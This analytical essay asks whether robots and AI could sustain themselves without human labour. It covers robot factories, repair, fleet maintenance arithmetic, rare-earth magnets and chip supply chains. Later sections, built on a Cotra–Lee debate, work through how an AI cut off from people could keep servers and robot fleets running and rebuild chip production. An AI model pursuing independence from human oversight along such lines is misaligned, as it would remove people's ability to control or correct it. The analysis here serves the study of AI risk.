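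Khaama Press reports a stronger claim from company officials, who say robots with cameras and touch sensors pick up small components and install them precisely. It isn't clear whether these robots are humanoids or the collaborative arms. Arms have assembled products for decades, but humanoids that could fit small parts into other humanoids would be doing some of the most difficult work in the factory.

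There is little independent evidence. *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026) traces the announcement to the company's own post on WeChat, a Chinese social network. MixNews relies on a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, which describes people and robots working together. It notes that UBTECH hasn't disclosed how much of the work its robots do on their own.

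The more modest claim is believable, because Figure 02 did similar work at BMW. But there is no good evidence yet that humanoids have assembled a complete humanoid, or even wired one. A convincing demonstration would record every human intervention over several weeks of normal production. Without such a record, a company could truthfully advertise "robots making robots" even if its humanoids only brought boxes to human assemblers.

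### Why people still do the rest

FANUC's example suggests that much of the remaining human work is a matter of cost. A company saves money by automating a step if

F/N + c < w × t,

where F is the cost of designing, building and debugging the machine, N the number of products it will handle before the design changes, c its running cost per product, w the cost of an hour of human work and t the hours a person needs per product.

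Suppose a machine for fitting a cable costs $500,000 to develop and 50 cents per robot to run. A person paid $30 an hour does the same job in six minutes, which costs $3 per robot. The machine saves $2.50 per robot, so it pays for itself after 200,000 robots. A factory that makes 10,000 humanoids a year would take 20 years to make that many, and would probably have changed the robot's design several times by then.

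High volumes make the same investment worthwhile even with old technology. In the early 1920s, A.O. Smith, a manufacturer in Milwaukee, built a plant that could finish a car frame every eight seconds without computers. The plant, which ran until 1958, needed 180 operators to make up to 10,000 frames a day. Working by hand, 2,000 people had made 3,000 a day. At the plant's rate, the company would have recovered the cost of the imaginary cable machine in 20 days.

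Factories that automated too much for their volume or product did badly. In 1984, Apple opened a Macintosh plant where machines did more than 90% of the assembly. The plant couldn't adjust as components got smaller, and it closed in 1992. IBM gave up on a fully automated keyboard factory because its fixed equipment couldn't handle variations in the product. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replaced robots with people and called "excessive automation" a mistake.

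These failures had technical causes as well as financial ones. Tom Hedberg, an engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, says that factories in the 1980s lacked computing power and that many early robots were unreliable. Better technology has removed some of those limits, but companies still automate the cheapest steps first, so the remaining steps tend to be the most expensive to automate. Enno de Boer of the consultancy McKinsey says that eliminating "the last 30 percent" of operators is inherently costly.

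Humanoid makers are in a poor position to pay for automated assembly. Denain and Rivière say these companies have invested little in highly automated lines because demand hasn't required it. FANUC, by contrast, can spread the cost of its machines over thousands of robots a month. Fabco-Air makes many products in small numbers but can still machine parts overnight, because a new part mostly needs a new program. In assembly, however, a new part may require a new gripper, fixture and feeder.

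General-purpose robots could change this calculation. If the same humanoid could learn to fit one cable today and a different one next month, its purchase price would be spread over many tasks, and F would be little more than the cost of training it. Companies could then automate production runs too small to justify a special machine. The robot could even be slower than a person, as long as each finished job cost less.

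As long as human labour is cheaper, companies will have people do some tasks that could be automated. If robots suddenly had to do without people, they would first have to build the machines for those tasks.

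## Who repairs robots, and could robots do it?

Even FANUC, whose robot factory can run for weeks without assembly workers, leaves maintenance to people. A few humanoids can now change their own batteries, but human technicians do nearly all other repairs. To take over, robots would need to be skilled enough to repair one another and reliable enough that repairs didn't take up all their time.

### What wears out

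The reduction gear often limits the life of a robot's joint. Many humanoids and small arms use strain-wave gears, in which a thin steel cup flexes with every turn of the motor. Over thousands of hours, the bearing inside the cup roughens and the teeth wear, so the joint loosens and the hand no longer goes exactly where the software sends it.

Harmonic Drive, the best-known maker, rates many of these gears at 7,000 hours, the age by which it expects one gear in ten to have failed at the rated load and speed. For other conditions, engineers use the formula

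life = 7,000 hours × (T₀/T)³ × (n₀/n),

where T is the average turning force on the gear, n is its average speed, and T₀ and n₀ are the rated values. Because of the cube, a gear at half its rated load lasts eight times as long, while one that carries 26% too much lasts only half as long. A designer who saves weight by putting a smaller gear in the wrist may therefore pay for it in repairs.

More joints also make a breakdown more likely. If an industrial arm has six of these gears, all working at their rated load, the chance that none has failed after 7,000 hours is 0.9⁶, or 53%. For a humanoid with 30, it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Real robots should do better, because most joints carry less than the rated load most of the time.

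Cables break because repeated bending cracks the metal. Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its machines to survive at least 20 million bends, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. In October 2026, a Figure 03 humanoid took 1.2 million steps in nine days on a treadmill, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026). Each leg took half of those steps, or about 67,000 a day. At that pace, a wire that bends once per stride would reach 20 million bends in about 300 days.

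Hands are prone to failure because they knock against things all day, their gears and cables are small, and heat builds up in the forearm, which was the part that failed most often on Figure 02. Fingertip sensors lie under soft pads that wear away. Cameras get dirty or shift slightly in their mounts, which throws off the robot's aim even though nothing has broken. Batteries lose capacity with every charge.

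### Finding and fixing a fault

Suppose that the gear in a humanoid's wrist is wearing out. A repair would go roughly like this:

1. The robot's software notices that the wrist motor draws more current than it used to for the same movement, or that the joint lags behind the motor.
2. A technician finds the cause. A worn gear, a damaged cable and a faulty sensor can all produce similar readings, so the technician may move the wrist by hand, swap a cable or run the motor on its own.
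3. The technician opens the forearm, unplugs the cables, takes out the actuator and fits a new one.
4. Software calibrates the joint.
5. The robot moves the wrist through its full range, first empty and then under load, before it goes back to work.

Software can already do much of the first, fourth and fifth steps. Finding the cause is harder when the fault comes and goes, as with a cracked wire that loses contact only when the elbow bends. The technician then has to bend and tug the cables while watching the readings. Opening the forearm without damaging anything else requires a touch that robot hands still lack.

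In Tokyo, the internet company GMO sends engineers to customers to repair humanoid robots. Engadget's *Japanese company develops a humanoid robot 'ambulance' for on-the-spot repairs* describes their van, which carries diagnostic equipment, tools, spare parts and a complete spare humanoid. If the engineers can't fix a robot on the spot, they leave the spare in its place and take the broken one to a workshop. GMO started the service because its customers had lost working time when damaged robots were sent away for repair. It has one van, which serves only the robots GMO supplies, and the company presents the service as preparation for a time when humanoids are more common.

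### How often robots break down

Makers of industrial arms commonly claim tens of thousands of operating hours between failures, and they schedule maintenance infrequently. FANUC's manuals for many of its arms, for example, call for new grease every three years or 11,520 hours. Having few joints, a solid base and repetitive movements helps make these arms reliable. But the failure figures come from companies that sell the arms, and may leave out faults that customers fix themselves.

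Large warehouse robot fleets need permanent maintenance staff. Amazon, which has more than a million robots, says that its highly automated warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, needs 30% more people in reliability, maintenance and engineering jobs than its older sites. Amazon cites this as evidence that robots create skilled work. It is also evidence that automation has so far moved some labour from handling goods to looking after machines, although the percentage doesn't measure how often the robots fail.

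The most useful number for humanoids, the average time between failures, is missing. Figure says that Figure 02 had "minimal hardware failures" in its 1,250 hours at BMW, but doesn't say how many. Two failures would average one every 625 hours, and ten would average one every 125.

Figure's package-sorting livestream gives a rough lower limit on mean time between failures. The robots reportedly worked for 200 hours without a hardware failure, and the pace of one package every 2.9 seconds suggests that only one sorted at a time. By the same formula as for life tests, a robot that failed every 87 hours on average, or about every four days, would have a 10% chance of lasting that long. Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test* adds that a robot with a problem could leave for maintenance while another took over, so the length of the broadcast is a poor measure of how long one robot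 lasts.

The treadmill run tested a single robot for 216 hours. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, described it as a side project meant to run the robot until it failed and expose faults that short demonstrations miss. The robot took about as many steps as Figure estimates Figure 02 took during its entire time at BMW. But Le Fil Robotique notes that the robot drew its power from a cable, so the run didn't test the battery, and walking on a treadmill does little to test the hands.

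Companies more often publish a robot's success rate at its task than how often it breaks down, and one can't be worked out from the other. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics and car maker, says its humanoid's success rate at supplying nuts to a car assembly station rose from 90.2% in March 2026 to 98% four months later, compared with 99% for people. Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) calculates that 98% means almost eight failed cycles in an eight-hour shift, twice as many as for a person. It adds that Xiaomi hasn't disclosed how many times people intervened, how long they took to correct an error or how often the robot needed servicing.

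Better data may not be available until more humanoids do ordinary jobs. In the first half of 2026, over 60% of humanoid shipments went to entertainment, data collection or research, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint, quoted in Hindustan Times.

### How many repairers does a fleet need?

Without reliable failure rates, the best that anyone can do is work out what different rates would mean. Suppose that 1,000 robots run nonstop, that each breaks down every 500 hours on average, and that each repair takes four hours of work. The fleet has two breakdowns an hour, so the number of repairers at work at any moment is

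(1,000/500) × 4 = 8.

A week has 168 hours and a full-time job is about 40, so the company needs 8 × 168/40, or about 34 technicians. If each technician works 1,800 hours a year after holidays, the company needs 39. In practice it would want a few more, because breakdowns sometimes come in clusters and broken robots would otherwise pile up.

Now suppose that robots do the repairs as quickly as people. If a repair takes R hours and a robot runs for M hours between failures, the share of working robots that must be busy with repairs is

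r = R/M.

In the example this is 4/500, or 0.8%. If the robots broke down every 20 hours and each repair took 10 hours, half of the working robots would have to repair the others. At r = 1, every working robot is repairing another, leaving none for other work. Above that, robots break down faster than the fleet can repair them.

The broken robots are idle too. For every working robot, r robots are under repair, so the share of the whole fleet that is free for other work is (1 − r)/(1 + r).

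| Hours between failures | Hours per repair | Share of working robots doing repairs | Robots free for other work, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 | 0.8% | 984 |
| 168 (one week) | 10 | 6% | 888 |
| 20 | 10 | 50% | 333 |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 0 |

Robots are usually slower than people, often by a factor of three to ten, so a repair that takes a person four hours would take a robot 12 to 40. If each robot failed every 500 hours, repairs would occupy only 2.4% to 8% of the working robots, which a fleet could easily spare. With a failure every 50 hours, the slowest repairs would occupy 80% of them. The average time per successful repair also doubles if only half of all attempts work, even if the failed ones do no further damage.

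So robots that run for hundreds of hours between failures could be slow, clumsy repairers and still keep a fleet going, if they can do every repair. Faults they can't fix are a bigger threat. A robot that fails every 500 hours breaks down about 17.5 times a year. If other robots can't fix 1% of those breakdowns, the fleet loses about 16% of its members every year. A company with human technicians would barely notice these faults, because it would call someone in to fix them.

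### Batteries, modules and materials that heal

Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, lists 21 technologies that AI systems would need to sustain themselves in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024). They include self-diagnosis, self-repair, a supply of spare parts, and prediction of hardware wear. He asked language models to rate how hard each would be to achieve with and without human help, and concluded that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century. That forecast deserves little weight because it rests on chatbot output from 2024. The list is more useful because it shows what attempts to replace the technician leave out, since most deal with only one or two of its items.

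Changing a battery is the maintenance job that humanoids do best. *UBTech unveils ‘world’s first’ humanoid robot to autonomously swap its own battery* (Edwards, 2025) describes the Walker S2, which carries two packs. When one runs low, after about two hours of walking or four of standing, the robot goes to a charging station, takes the pack out of its own back, puts it in an empty slot and fits a fresh one. The other pack keeps it running during the swap, which UBTECH claims takes no more than three minutes. Previously, a person had to swap the battery, according to heise's *Working 24/7*, which puts the recharging time at up to 90 minutes. A robot that walked for two hours and then recharged for 90 minutes would work 57% of the time, compared with almost 98% if it swapped its battery in three minutes.

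The swap is easy to automate because engineers designed the battery, the slot and the station for it, and the robot makes the same movement every time. But the packs still wear out. A pack that ran for two hours and charged for 90 minutes, day and night, would go through nearly seven charges a day. If it lasted 2,000 charges, it would wear out in under ten months. People still make the replacement packs, and they presumably repair the station when it fails.

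Engineers could treat other parts the same way by building robots from modules that come off quickly. This mostly saves the customer's time. If changing a forearm takes 15 minutes and repairing it on a workbench takes four hours, the robot is back at work after the change, but someone still has to do the repair. GMO does the same with a whole robot by keeping a spare humanoid. Modules would help more by sparing repair robots the hardest part of the work, since a robot that can't feel its way around the inside of a forearm might still manage to unlatch one. Human technicians, or a separate purpose-built machine, would then do the delicate work on the bench. A fleet's operator could also throw broken forearms away, but only while it had new ones.

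Materials that heal could make some repairs unnecessary. Lee says nobody knows how to use ordinary manufacturing to reproduce the way a cut finger heals. A group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel has managed a limited version in soft robots, with grippers and artificial muscles made of a rubbery polymer. The polymer's chemical bonds open when it is warm and form again as it cools, so the two sides of a cut grow back together. In the early versions, people had to supply the heat. The method suits skin, fingertip pads and air-filled muscles, but it can't replace the metal on a worn gear tooth or fix a burnt-out motor.

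Data centres suit repair robots better than most settings, since the racks stand in straight rows and hold thousands of identical parts. Robots have handled the cartridges in tape libraries for decades. More recently, the Chinese company Alibaba has described a robot that finds a failed hard drive, pulls it out and inserts a new one. Server makers had already designed such drives to slide out of the front of the server so that people could change them quickly. Technicians still do most of the work behind the front panel, such as replacing circuit boards, tracing bad cables and mending leaks in the cooling system. They also repair the robot and restock it with drives.

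### Robot metabolism

Lipson's group made the most ambitious attempt, building self-repairing robots from magnetic bars. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) sets two conditions for robot metabolism. A robot must grow or heal without physical help, except from robots made of the same components. It may take in only energy and robot parts of the types it already uses.

Each bar, called a Truss Link, weighs 280 grams and can extend from 28 to 43 centimetres. The magnet at each end swivels, so bars can join at almost any angle without careful alignment. Six bars can form a tetrahedron (a pyramid with a triangular base) that moves by toppling over. A seventh bar, hung from the tetrahedron as a walking stick, makes it about two-thirds faster on a slope.

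To test self-repair, the researchers gave the pyramid a "dead" walking stick. When a bar's battery runs low, its program makes it contract fully and pull in its magnets, which releases it from the other bars. The robot crawled to a spare bar and latched on to it. The dead stick then let go and rolled down the slope. The robot toppled twice to get into position, picked up the spare, swung it inside the pyramid and walked off. The repair took a little over six minutes.

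The robot did replace one part with another, but a human operator had to see which part had failed, find the spare and plan each move. In every physical experiment, a person steered the bars from a keyboard, either directly or by starting short programmed movements. People had also built the bars from bought components costing more than $200 apiece, and put the spare within reach on a slope that the robot needed in order to pick it up.

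The dead bar was also unusually easy to remove, because it still had enough power to contract and release its magnets. A bar with a seized motor or a burnt-out circuit might stay attached, and the robot would have to pull it off. In another test, the researchers let robots drop from a 30-centimetre ledge. The magnets came apart before anything broke, and the operator sometimes managed to put the pieces back together, but on several attempts the bars rolled out of reach.

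Robots could also help each other. A pyramid on a raised platform reached down through a slot and held up the middle of a flat arrangement of bars while the loose ends joined to form another pyramid. After 61 trials with various set-ups, the researchers settled on one that worked in three of ten attempts. Operator mistakes, low batteries and lost Wi-Fi connections caused many of the failures. The group plans to work on better control software, which might prevent some of these, but the bars would first need sensors to detect where they are and what has gone wrong.

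Robots made of magnetic bars are easier to repair than humanoids because every bar is the same, so any spare fits anywhere. A humanoid made entirely from one kind of module would also be easy to repair, but probably weak and heavy. Wyder and colleagues' robots had a milder version of this problem, since joints of more than four bars were more likely to come apart under the robot's own weight.

### Machines that nobody can reach

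When repairs are impossible, engineers can instead build machines that last without them. NASA's Mars rover Opportunity was planned to last 90 Martian days but ran for more than 14 years, until a dust storm cut off its solar power in 2018. Its twin, Spirit, lost the use of a front wheel after two years and kept going for several more by driving backwards and dragging it.

No one touched either rover after launch, but people on Earth diagnosed the faults, wrote new software and planned routes that spared the damaged parts. The rovers also wore out slowly because they did very little. Opportunity covered about 45 kilometres in its lifetime, while Figure 03 walked twelve times as far in nine days on the treadmill. The two rovers' original missions cost roughly $800 million in total, and a factory robot has to do far more work for a tiny fraction of that price.

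Computers are easier to leave unattended, since most of their parts don't move. In 2018, Microsoft sank a sealed cylinder containing 864 servers off Scotland's Orkney Islands for two years. The company reported that the servers failed at about an eighth of the rate of comparable ones on land. It suspected that the dry nitrogen inside had prevented corrosion, and that the absence of people who might knock parts loose had also helped. The results suggest that technicians cause some of the faults in data centres on land. Microsoft has since given up on undersea data centres.

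An AI system that had lost its human technicians could use the same approach to keep running for a while. If 2% of its servers failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 82% would still be working after ten years. Power would probably be the more urgent problem, because the undersea servers depended on a cable from land and on people who kept the grid running. The number of working servers in a sealed data centre can also only fall, whereas Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI requires the population to grow.

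### Starship's delivery robots

In the conversation with Cotra, Lee argues that maintenance will slow the spread of robots, using the example of a much simpler machine, Starship's sidewalk robot, which is a box on wheels that delivers lunch at four miles an hour. Lee had seen these robots at George Mason University in Virginia six years earlier and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but most places still don't have its robots. Lee suspects this is because of thin profits, the labour needed to maintain the robots, and the engineering needed to make them more reliable and easier to repair.

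This is weak evidence about repair. Lee admits he can't tell exactly why the robots haven't spread faster. He has no repair costs for them, and weak demand or local rules could also have held the company back. But the general point is sound, because repair adds w × R/M to the cost of every hour a robot works, where w is the technician's hourly cost, R is the length of a repair in hours, and M is the number of hours the robot works between repairs. At $50 an hour, a four-hour repair every 500 hours adds 40 cents. A ten-hour repair every week of nonstop work adds $3, and one every 20 hours adds $25, which is probably more than an hour of carrying lunches brings in. Lee imagines a humanoid that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out, and he doubts any business could afford it.

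An AI that had to survive without people could tolerate much worse robots than a business could, because it would pay no wages and would only need to keep r well below 1. Lee accepts a version of this, saying that an AI that needed only a thousand humanoid bodies could manage with robots that broke down once a week, by constantly repairing or replacing them. The table supports this on labour, since if each robot needed a ten-hour repair every week, 888 of the thousand would still be free for other work.

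Lee thinks that an AI would need far more than a thousand bodies, but the share of robots needed for repairs doesn't depend on the size of the fleet. With the same failure rate, a fleet of ten million would also have about 6% of its working robots doing repairs. Fleet size does affect how long spare parts would last. A thousand robots that broke down every week would need about 50,000 repairs a year, and stored spares and scrapped machines could perhaps supply the parts for some time. Ten million would need about 500 million repairs a year, which would quickly use up any stockpile of motors, gears and cables.

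## Which parts and materials still need human labour?

Once the spare motors and chips ran out, robots would have to make new ones from ore and sand. Machines already do most of the heavy work and most of the precise work in both supply chains. People set up those machines, judge whether the product is good enough and deal with problems, and they have written down little of what they know.

### From the mine to a joint motor

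A joint motor contains copper wire, thin sheets of steel, bearings, a position sensor and permanent magnets. The reducer attached to the motor may be the component in shortest supply as production grows, but magnet supply has already delayed a robot programme. The strongest permanent magnets combine iron and boron with neodymium, one of 17 rare-earth elements. Manufacturers add a little dysprosium or terbium, two scarcer rare earths, to help magnets keep their strength in motors that run hot.

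The table lists the steps in producing the magnets, from the ground to the motor. China's shares are for 2024 and come from the International Energy Agency's overview *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. Companies rarely publish staff numbers for each step, so the column on people mostly describes the jobs each step requires.

| Step | What machines do | What people do | Suppliers |
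|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | Dig, haul and crush the ore, with driverless trucks at some large mines | Plan the mine, prepare blasts, lay pipes, repair machinery | China mines 60% of magnet rare earths |
| Separation | Pump dissolved ore through rows of tanks | Take samples, adjust acids and solvents, handle toxic waste | China refines 91% |
| Metal and alloy | Turn oxides into metal with electric current and cast the alloy | Tend the cells and furnaces, replace worn parts | Few plants outside China |
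| Magnets | Grind the alloy, press the powder in a magnetic field, bake and cut it | Set up presses and furnaces, trace the causes of weak magnets | China makes 94% of magnets of this baked type |
| Motors | Wind coils and insert magnets where volumes are high | Set up the line and do more by hand in small batches | Many companies |

Separation is difficult because the rare earths are chemically so alike. A plant mixes the dissolved ore with an oily solvent that takes up one element slightly more readily than the next. Suppose that each stage raises the ratio of neodymium to its neighbour praseodymium by a factor of 1.5. To get from equal amounts to 1,000 parts to one, the plant needs

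n = ln 1,000/ln 1.5 ≈ 17

stages. Real plants use hundreds of tanks, because they have to separate many elements and recover what each stage leaves behind. Pumps keep the liquids moving, but an error in the acidity of one tank spreads to the others, so operators keep checking and correcting.

Countries outside China have the ore and know the basic chemistry, but they still lack much of the equipment and experience. The IEA lists several gaps in their knowledge, including data on how the elements divide between the two liquids used to separate them, and practical experience of making magnets to industrial specifications. To make a magnet resist heat with very little dysprosium, manufacturers coat it with the metal and heat it until the metal spreads between the crystals. According to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026), only one company outside China supplies equipment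 for this process, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price. Even sulphuric acid, which refiners use to process rare earths and copper, had become a bottleneck by 2026.

### Robots with no arms

In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets containing them. Exports fell sharply for two months, and some carmakers abroad had to stop production. Elon Musk told investors that the "magnet issue" had also affected Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Tesla Humanoid Robot Plan Hampered by China Rare Earth Curbs* (2025). Fortune explains that the robot's arm motors need strong magnets to work in a small space without overheating.

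In October 2026, Musk said the controls had set Optimus back by two or three months. "We had robots with no arms," he said, according to Teslarati's *Why Elon Musk's target date for buying an Optimus robot is harder* (2026). This is his own estimate, and Tesla had other problems, such as the hands, which he called the hardest part of the project. Still, the few magnets it lacked are a clear example of a vitamin part, because Tesla could build the rest of the robot but had no substitute for them.

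The licensing rules were still in force on 1 December 2026, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In October 2025, China announced much wider controls covering five more elements, processing equipment and foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. It suspended these a month later for one year and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The chip industry faces a similar threat because it uses gallium and germanium. China has suspended its ban on selling them to the United States until 27 January, but exporters still need licences, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

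Tesla started producing Optimus robots in Fremont, California, in October 2026, and Musk wants to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that customers could receive the first robots in 2027. Musk says Tesla has to be able to make all the parts domestically, though Teslarati also reports that the company is approving suppliers in China.

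Replacing the Chinese magnets will take years. The IEA expects existing plants outside China and their planned expansions to meet less than a fifth of demand outside China in 2035. If every announced project went ahead, output would reach about 18,000 tons, counting only the rare earths in the metals, alloys and magnets. CursDeGuvernare's *Războiul roboților humanoizi* (2026) says one humanoid contains about 4.5 kilograms of magnets and cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of 6.5 million humanoids sold in 2035. Those robots would need about 29,000 tons of magnets. Roughly 30% of that weight is rare earths, so the robots would use nearly half of the 18,000 tons. The 4.5-kilogram figure may be too high, because the article relays an analysis that favours REalloys, an American rare-earth company.

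The magnet shortage shows how slowly an industry replaces one missing step, even when it has money, willing workers and published science. It doesn't show how much human labour magnets need, because the magnets existed and a government held them back.

### From quartz to a computer chip

Robots use many kinds of chip. The controller for a joint motor can be an old design that dozens of factories could make. The graphics processors in a robot's onboard computer are more advanced, and the AI models in data centres run on the most advanced chips.

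| Step | What machines do | What people do | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw silicon | Crush quartz and melt it with carbon in electric furnaces | Run the mines, feed and repair the furnaces | Mostly China |
| Wafers | Purify the silicon, grow a single crystal, slice and polish it | Load and clean equipment, find the causes of crystal faults | Five companies make most wafers |
| Circuits | Print, etch and coat the wafer, over and over | Maintain the machines, adjust settings, trace defects | TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the leading chips |
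| Memory | Make separate memory chips in a similar way | The same jobs | Three companies make nearly all the memory for AI processors |
| Packaging | Test and cut out the chips, then join processor and memory | Set up equipment, investigate failures | Mostly in East Asia |

Some parts of the supply chain depend on fewer suppliers than the table suggests. Wafer makers melt their silicon in crucibles of very pure quartz, most of which comes from two companies' mines near Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene shut the mines for weeks in 2024, and the industry kept running on its stockpiles.

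The tightest bottleneck is the extreme-ultraviolet lithography (EUV) machine, which prints the finest circuits. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells it. Each machine fires a powerful laser at tens of thousands of tin droplets a second, turning them into a glowing plasma. The plasma gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which mirrors project onto the wafer in the pattern of the circuit. Engineers can't simply build a smaller, slower version, because a laser too weak to create the plasma would produce no usable light. A stronger light source wouldn't necessarily help either. Splitting Infinity's *The future of lithography* points out that the light already blurs the pattern by knocking electrons loose in the material it strikes.

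### Inside a chip factory

Leading chip factories have automated almost all wafer handling. Vehicles on overhead rails carry sealed boxes of wafers between machines, software sets the order, and each machine unloads the box itself. A wafer goes through many hundreds of steps in about three months, and people rarely touch it.

Chip factories still employ a lot of people. When TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in 2020, it planned to make 20,000 wafers a month there with just over 1,600 employees. If each employee worked 1,800 hours a year, a wafer would take 12 hours of labour. A wafer holds about 60 of the largest AI processors, so each processor would take 12 minutes of labour in the factory. By comparison, the RoboFab humanoid factory would need 90 hours per robot, even at its planned full output. Neither figure includes labour at suppliers, and TSMC also relies on engineers from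 the firms that make its machines.

The remaining jobs are mostly the following:

- Technicians open the machines, clean the chambers, replace worn parts and check that the machine works as before.
- Process engineers adjust temperatures, gas flows and times when measurements begin to drift.
- Other engineers trace a defect back through hundreds of steps to the machine that caused it.
- Facilities staff keep up the supply of power, clean air, gases and extremely pure water.
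- Installation crews connect new machines, which can take months.

Lee expects that factories have already automated most of the routine work and need people mainly because machines break, though he says he doesn't know the industry well. He therefore doubts that removing the people would be hugely profitable. According to SemiAnalysis' *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool*, one EUV machine costs $225 million and can produce over $650 million in finished wafers a year, though the wafers need many other machines too. If the 1,600 people earned $100,000 each, their pay would total $160 million a year, only about a quarter of the value of the wafers that pass through that one machine.

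Lost time is a much stronger reason to automate than wages. An idle EUV machine holds up about $74,000 of wafers an hour, so a robot that repaired it faster would soon pay for itself. But a clumsy robot could do enormous damage, so factories will probably want proof of its skill before they let it open the machine. Cotra says TSMC isn't expanding fast enough for the demand she expects from AI companies. Clara Collier, who moderated her conversation with Lee, noted that the United States lacks trained people for new factories. These shortages of manufacturing capacity and trained workers would make automation worth more than the wages it saves.

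### If every chip worker disappeared

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Lee's reason is that thousands of workers know details such as which setting on a particular machine prevents a particular fault.

This kind of knowledge, which workers have but haven't written down, is called tacit knowledge. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, says that engineers at companies making graphics processors also learn much of their craft through apprenticeship and experience. Intel's long-standing "Copy Exactly" policy requires new factories to duplicate the equipment and settings of the factory where engineers developed the process, because nobody can be sure which small differences matter.

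TSMC's experience in Arizona suggests that experts can pass this knowledge on fairly quickly, though in Lee's scenario those experts would be gone. In 2023 the company delayed opening its factory there because it couldn't find enough skilled installers, and it sent technicians from Taiwan. The factory was producing chips by the end of 2024, reportedly with as few defects as TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

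Cotra has two replies. One is that AI systems will already have the knowledge, because companies will have trained them on it to make money. This is plausible inside a chip factory, where sensors record nearly everything the machines do and an idle hour is expensive. It is less convincing for the thousands of products the factory buys. Collier asked about these, since companies may have little reason to train an AI on some obscure component. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover such work, much as language models learned many intellectual tasks at once. Even then, the knowledge might be split between rival companies, and the AIs would have to find and combine it.

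Her other reply is that a sufficiently intelligent AI could relearn the work by reading and by trial and error. If a chip wafer takes three months to make, an AI that waits for each result before starting the next experiment gets only 40 attempts in ten years. But it could run many experiments in parallel and test short sequences of steps separately, as engineers do now.

The AI could also start with chips that forgive mistakes. If defects fall at random on the wafer, the share of working chips is about

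e^(−A × D),

where A is the area of a chip in square centimetres and D the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. A large AI processor has an area of about 8 square centimetres. At a good factory's 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45% of these processors would work. At ten times as many defects, only one in 3,000 would. But a chip of 0.1 square centimetres, which is big enough for a motor controller, would still work 90% of the time. A badly run factory could therefore keep robots' joints supplied long before it could make new AI processors.

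Cotra's replies suggest that Lee's estimate of decades is too long for an AI with both the records and capable robots, but they don't apply to an AI that has to learn the work without such robots. AI Impacts adds that an AI couldn't be confident in its untested skills, and that good hands alone wouldn't be enough, since most people have good hands and can't make chips.

### Could machines use a simpler supply chain?

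Some people in the AI risk debate argue that AI systems wouldn't have to restart today's chip industry. Companies designed that industry to make chips cheaply, and one designed for simplicity could do without EUV. For example, robots could fill huge warehouses with electron-beam machines, which draw the circuit directly on the wafer with a focused beam. These machines can draw finer lines than EUV and are far easier to build, but they are too slow for any company to use in mass production.

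The time an electron beam needs for one layer of a wafer is at least

t = D × A/I,

where D is the electric charge needed per square centimetre, A the area to draw and I the beam current. A standard wafer has an area of about 700 square centimetres. If the beam has to cover half of that, with a typical 100 millionths of a coulomb per square centimetre and a current of 10 billionths of an ampere, it takes 3.5 million seconds, or about 40 days.

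| Method | Time per wafer, for one layer | Machines needed to match one EUV machine |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | About 18 seconds (200 wafers an hour) | 1 |
| Many electron beams | About an hour | 200 |
| One electron beam | About 40 days | Nearly 200,000 |

The middle row shows the speed that Mapper, another Dutch company, was aiming for when it went bankrupt in 2018. Machines with over 250,000 beams exist, but they make the masks that hold the circuit patterns for ordinary lithography.

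A robot population that only had to replace its worn-out chips would need far fewer machines than these figures suggest. If a processor has 20 layers fine enough to need the electron beam, a single-beam machine would spend 810 days on each wafer, and a thousand machines would finish about 450 wafers a year. With 60 processors per wafer and 45% of them working, that is about 12,000 processors. If each lasted six years, the thousand machines could sustain a population of about 73,000, and a million machines could sustain 73 million. Low speed therefore isn't a decisive objection, even if these assumptions are too generous by a factor of ten.

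The rest of the factory is a bigger problem, because an electron beam replaces only the printing step. The robots would still have to grow pure crystals, deposit and etch layers a few atoms thick, and make dozens of very pure chemicals. Each electron-beam machine also needs a high vacuum, a table that moves with nanometre accuracy, and chips of its own. To find out how much smaller this industry would be than today's, engineers would have to apply NASA's closure procedure, adding every machine that makes a part for another machine.

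Using older technology is a less drastic way to simplify. Nvidia's A100, a processor with 54 billion transistors on which companies trained leading AI models in the early 2020s, was made with a TSMC process that didn't use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The ultraviolet machines it did use were still very complicated, but two companies know how to make them. Sam Zeloof, a student in New Jersey, made a much simpler chip in a garage in 2021, with 1,200 transistors, using second-hand equipment and bought wafers. His chip shows that a simple supply chain is possible for simple chips, but it is weak evidence about AI processors, since the A100 has 45 million times as many transistors.

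Motors are much easier to simplify. Designers can replace rare-earth magnets with ferrite magnets, which consist mainly of iron oxide, or use motors with no permanent magnets. Ferrite stores about a tenth as much magnetic energy in the same volume, so the motors would be bigger and heavier, and the robot's arms would need redesigning. Users can also consume less rare-earth material. Japan cut its total demand for rare earths by 30% after China restricted exports in 2010, according to the IEA.

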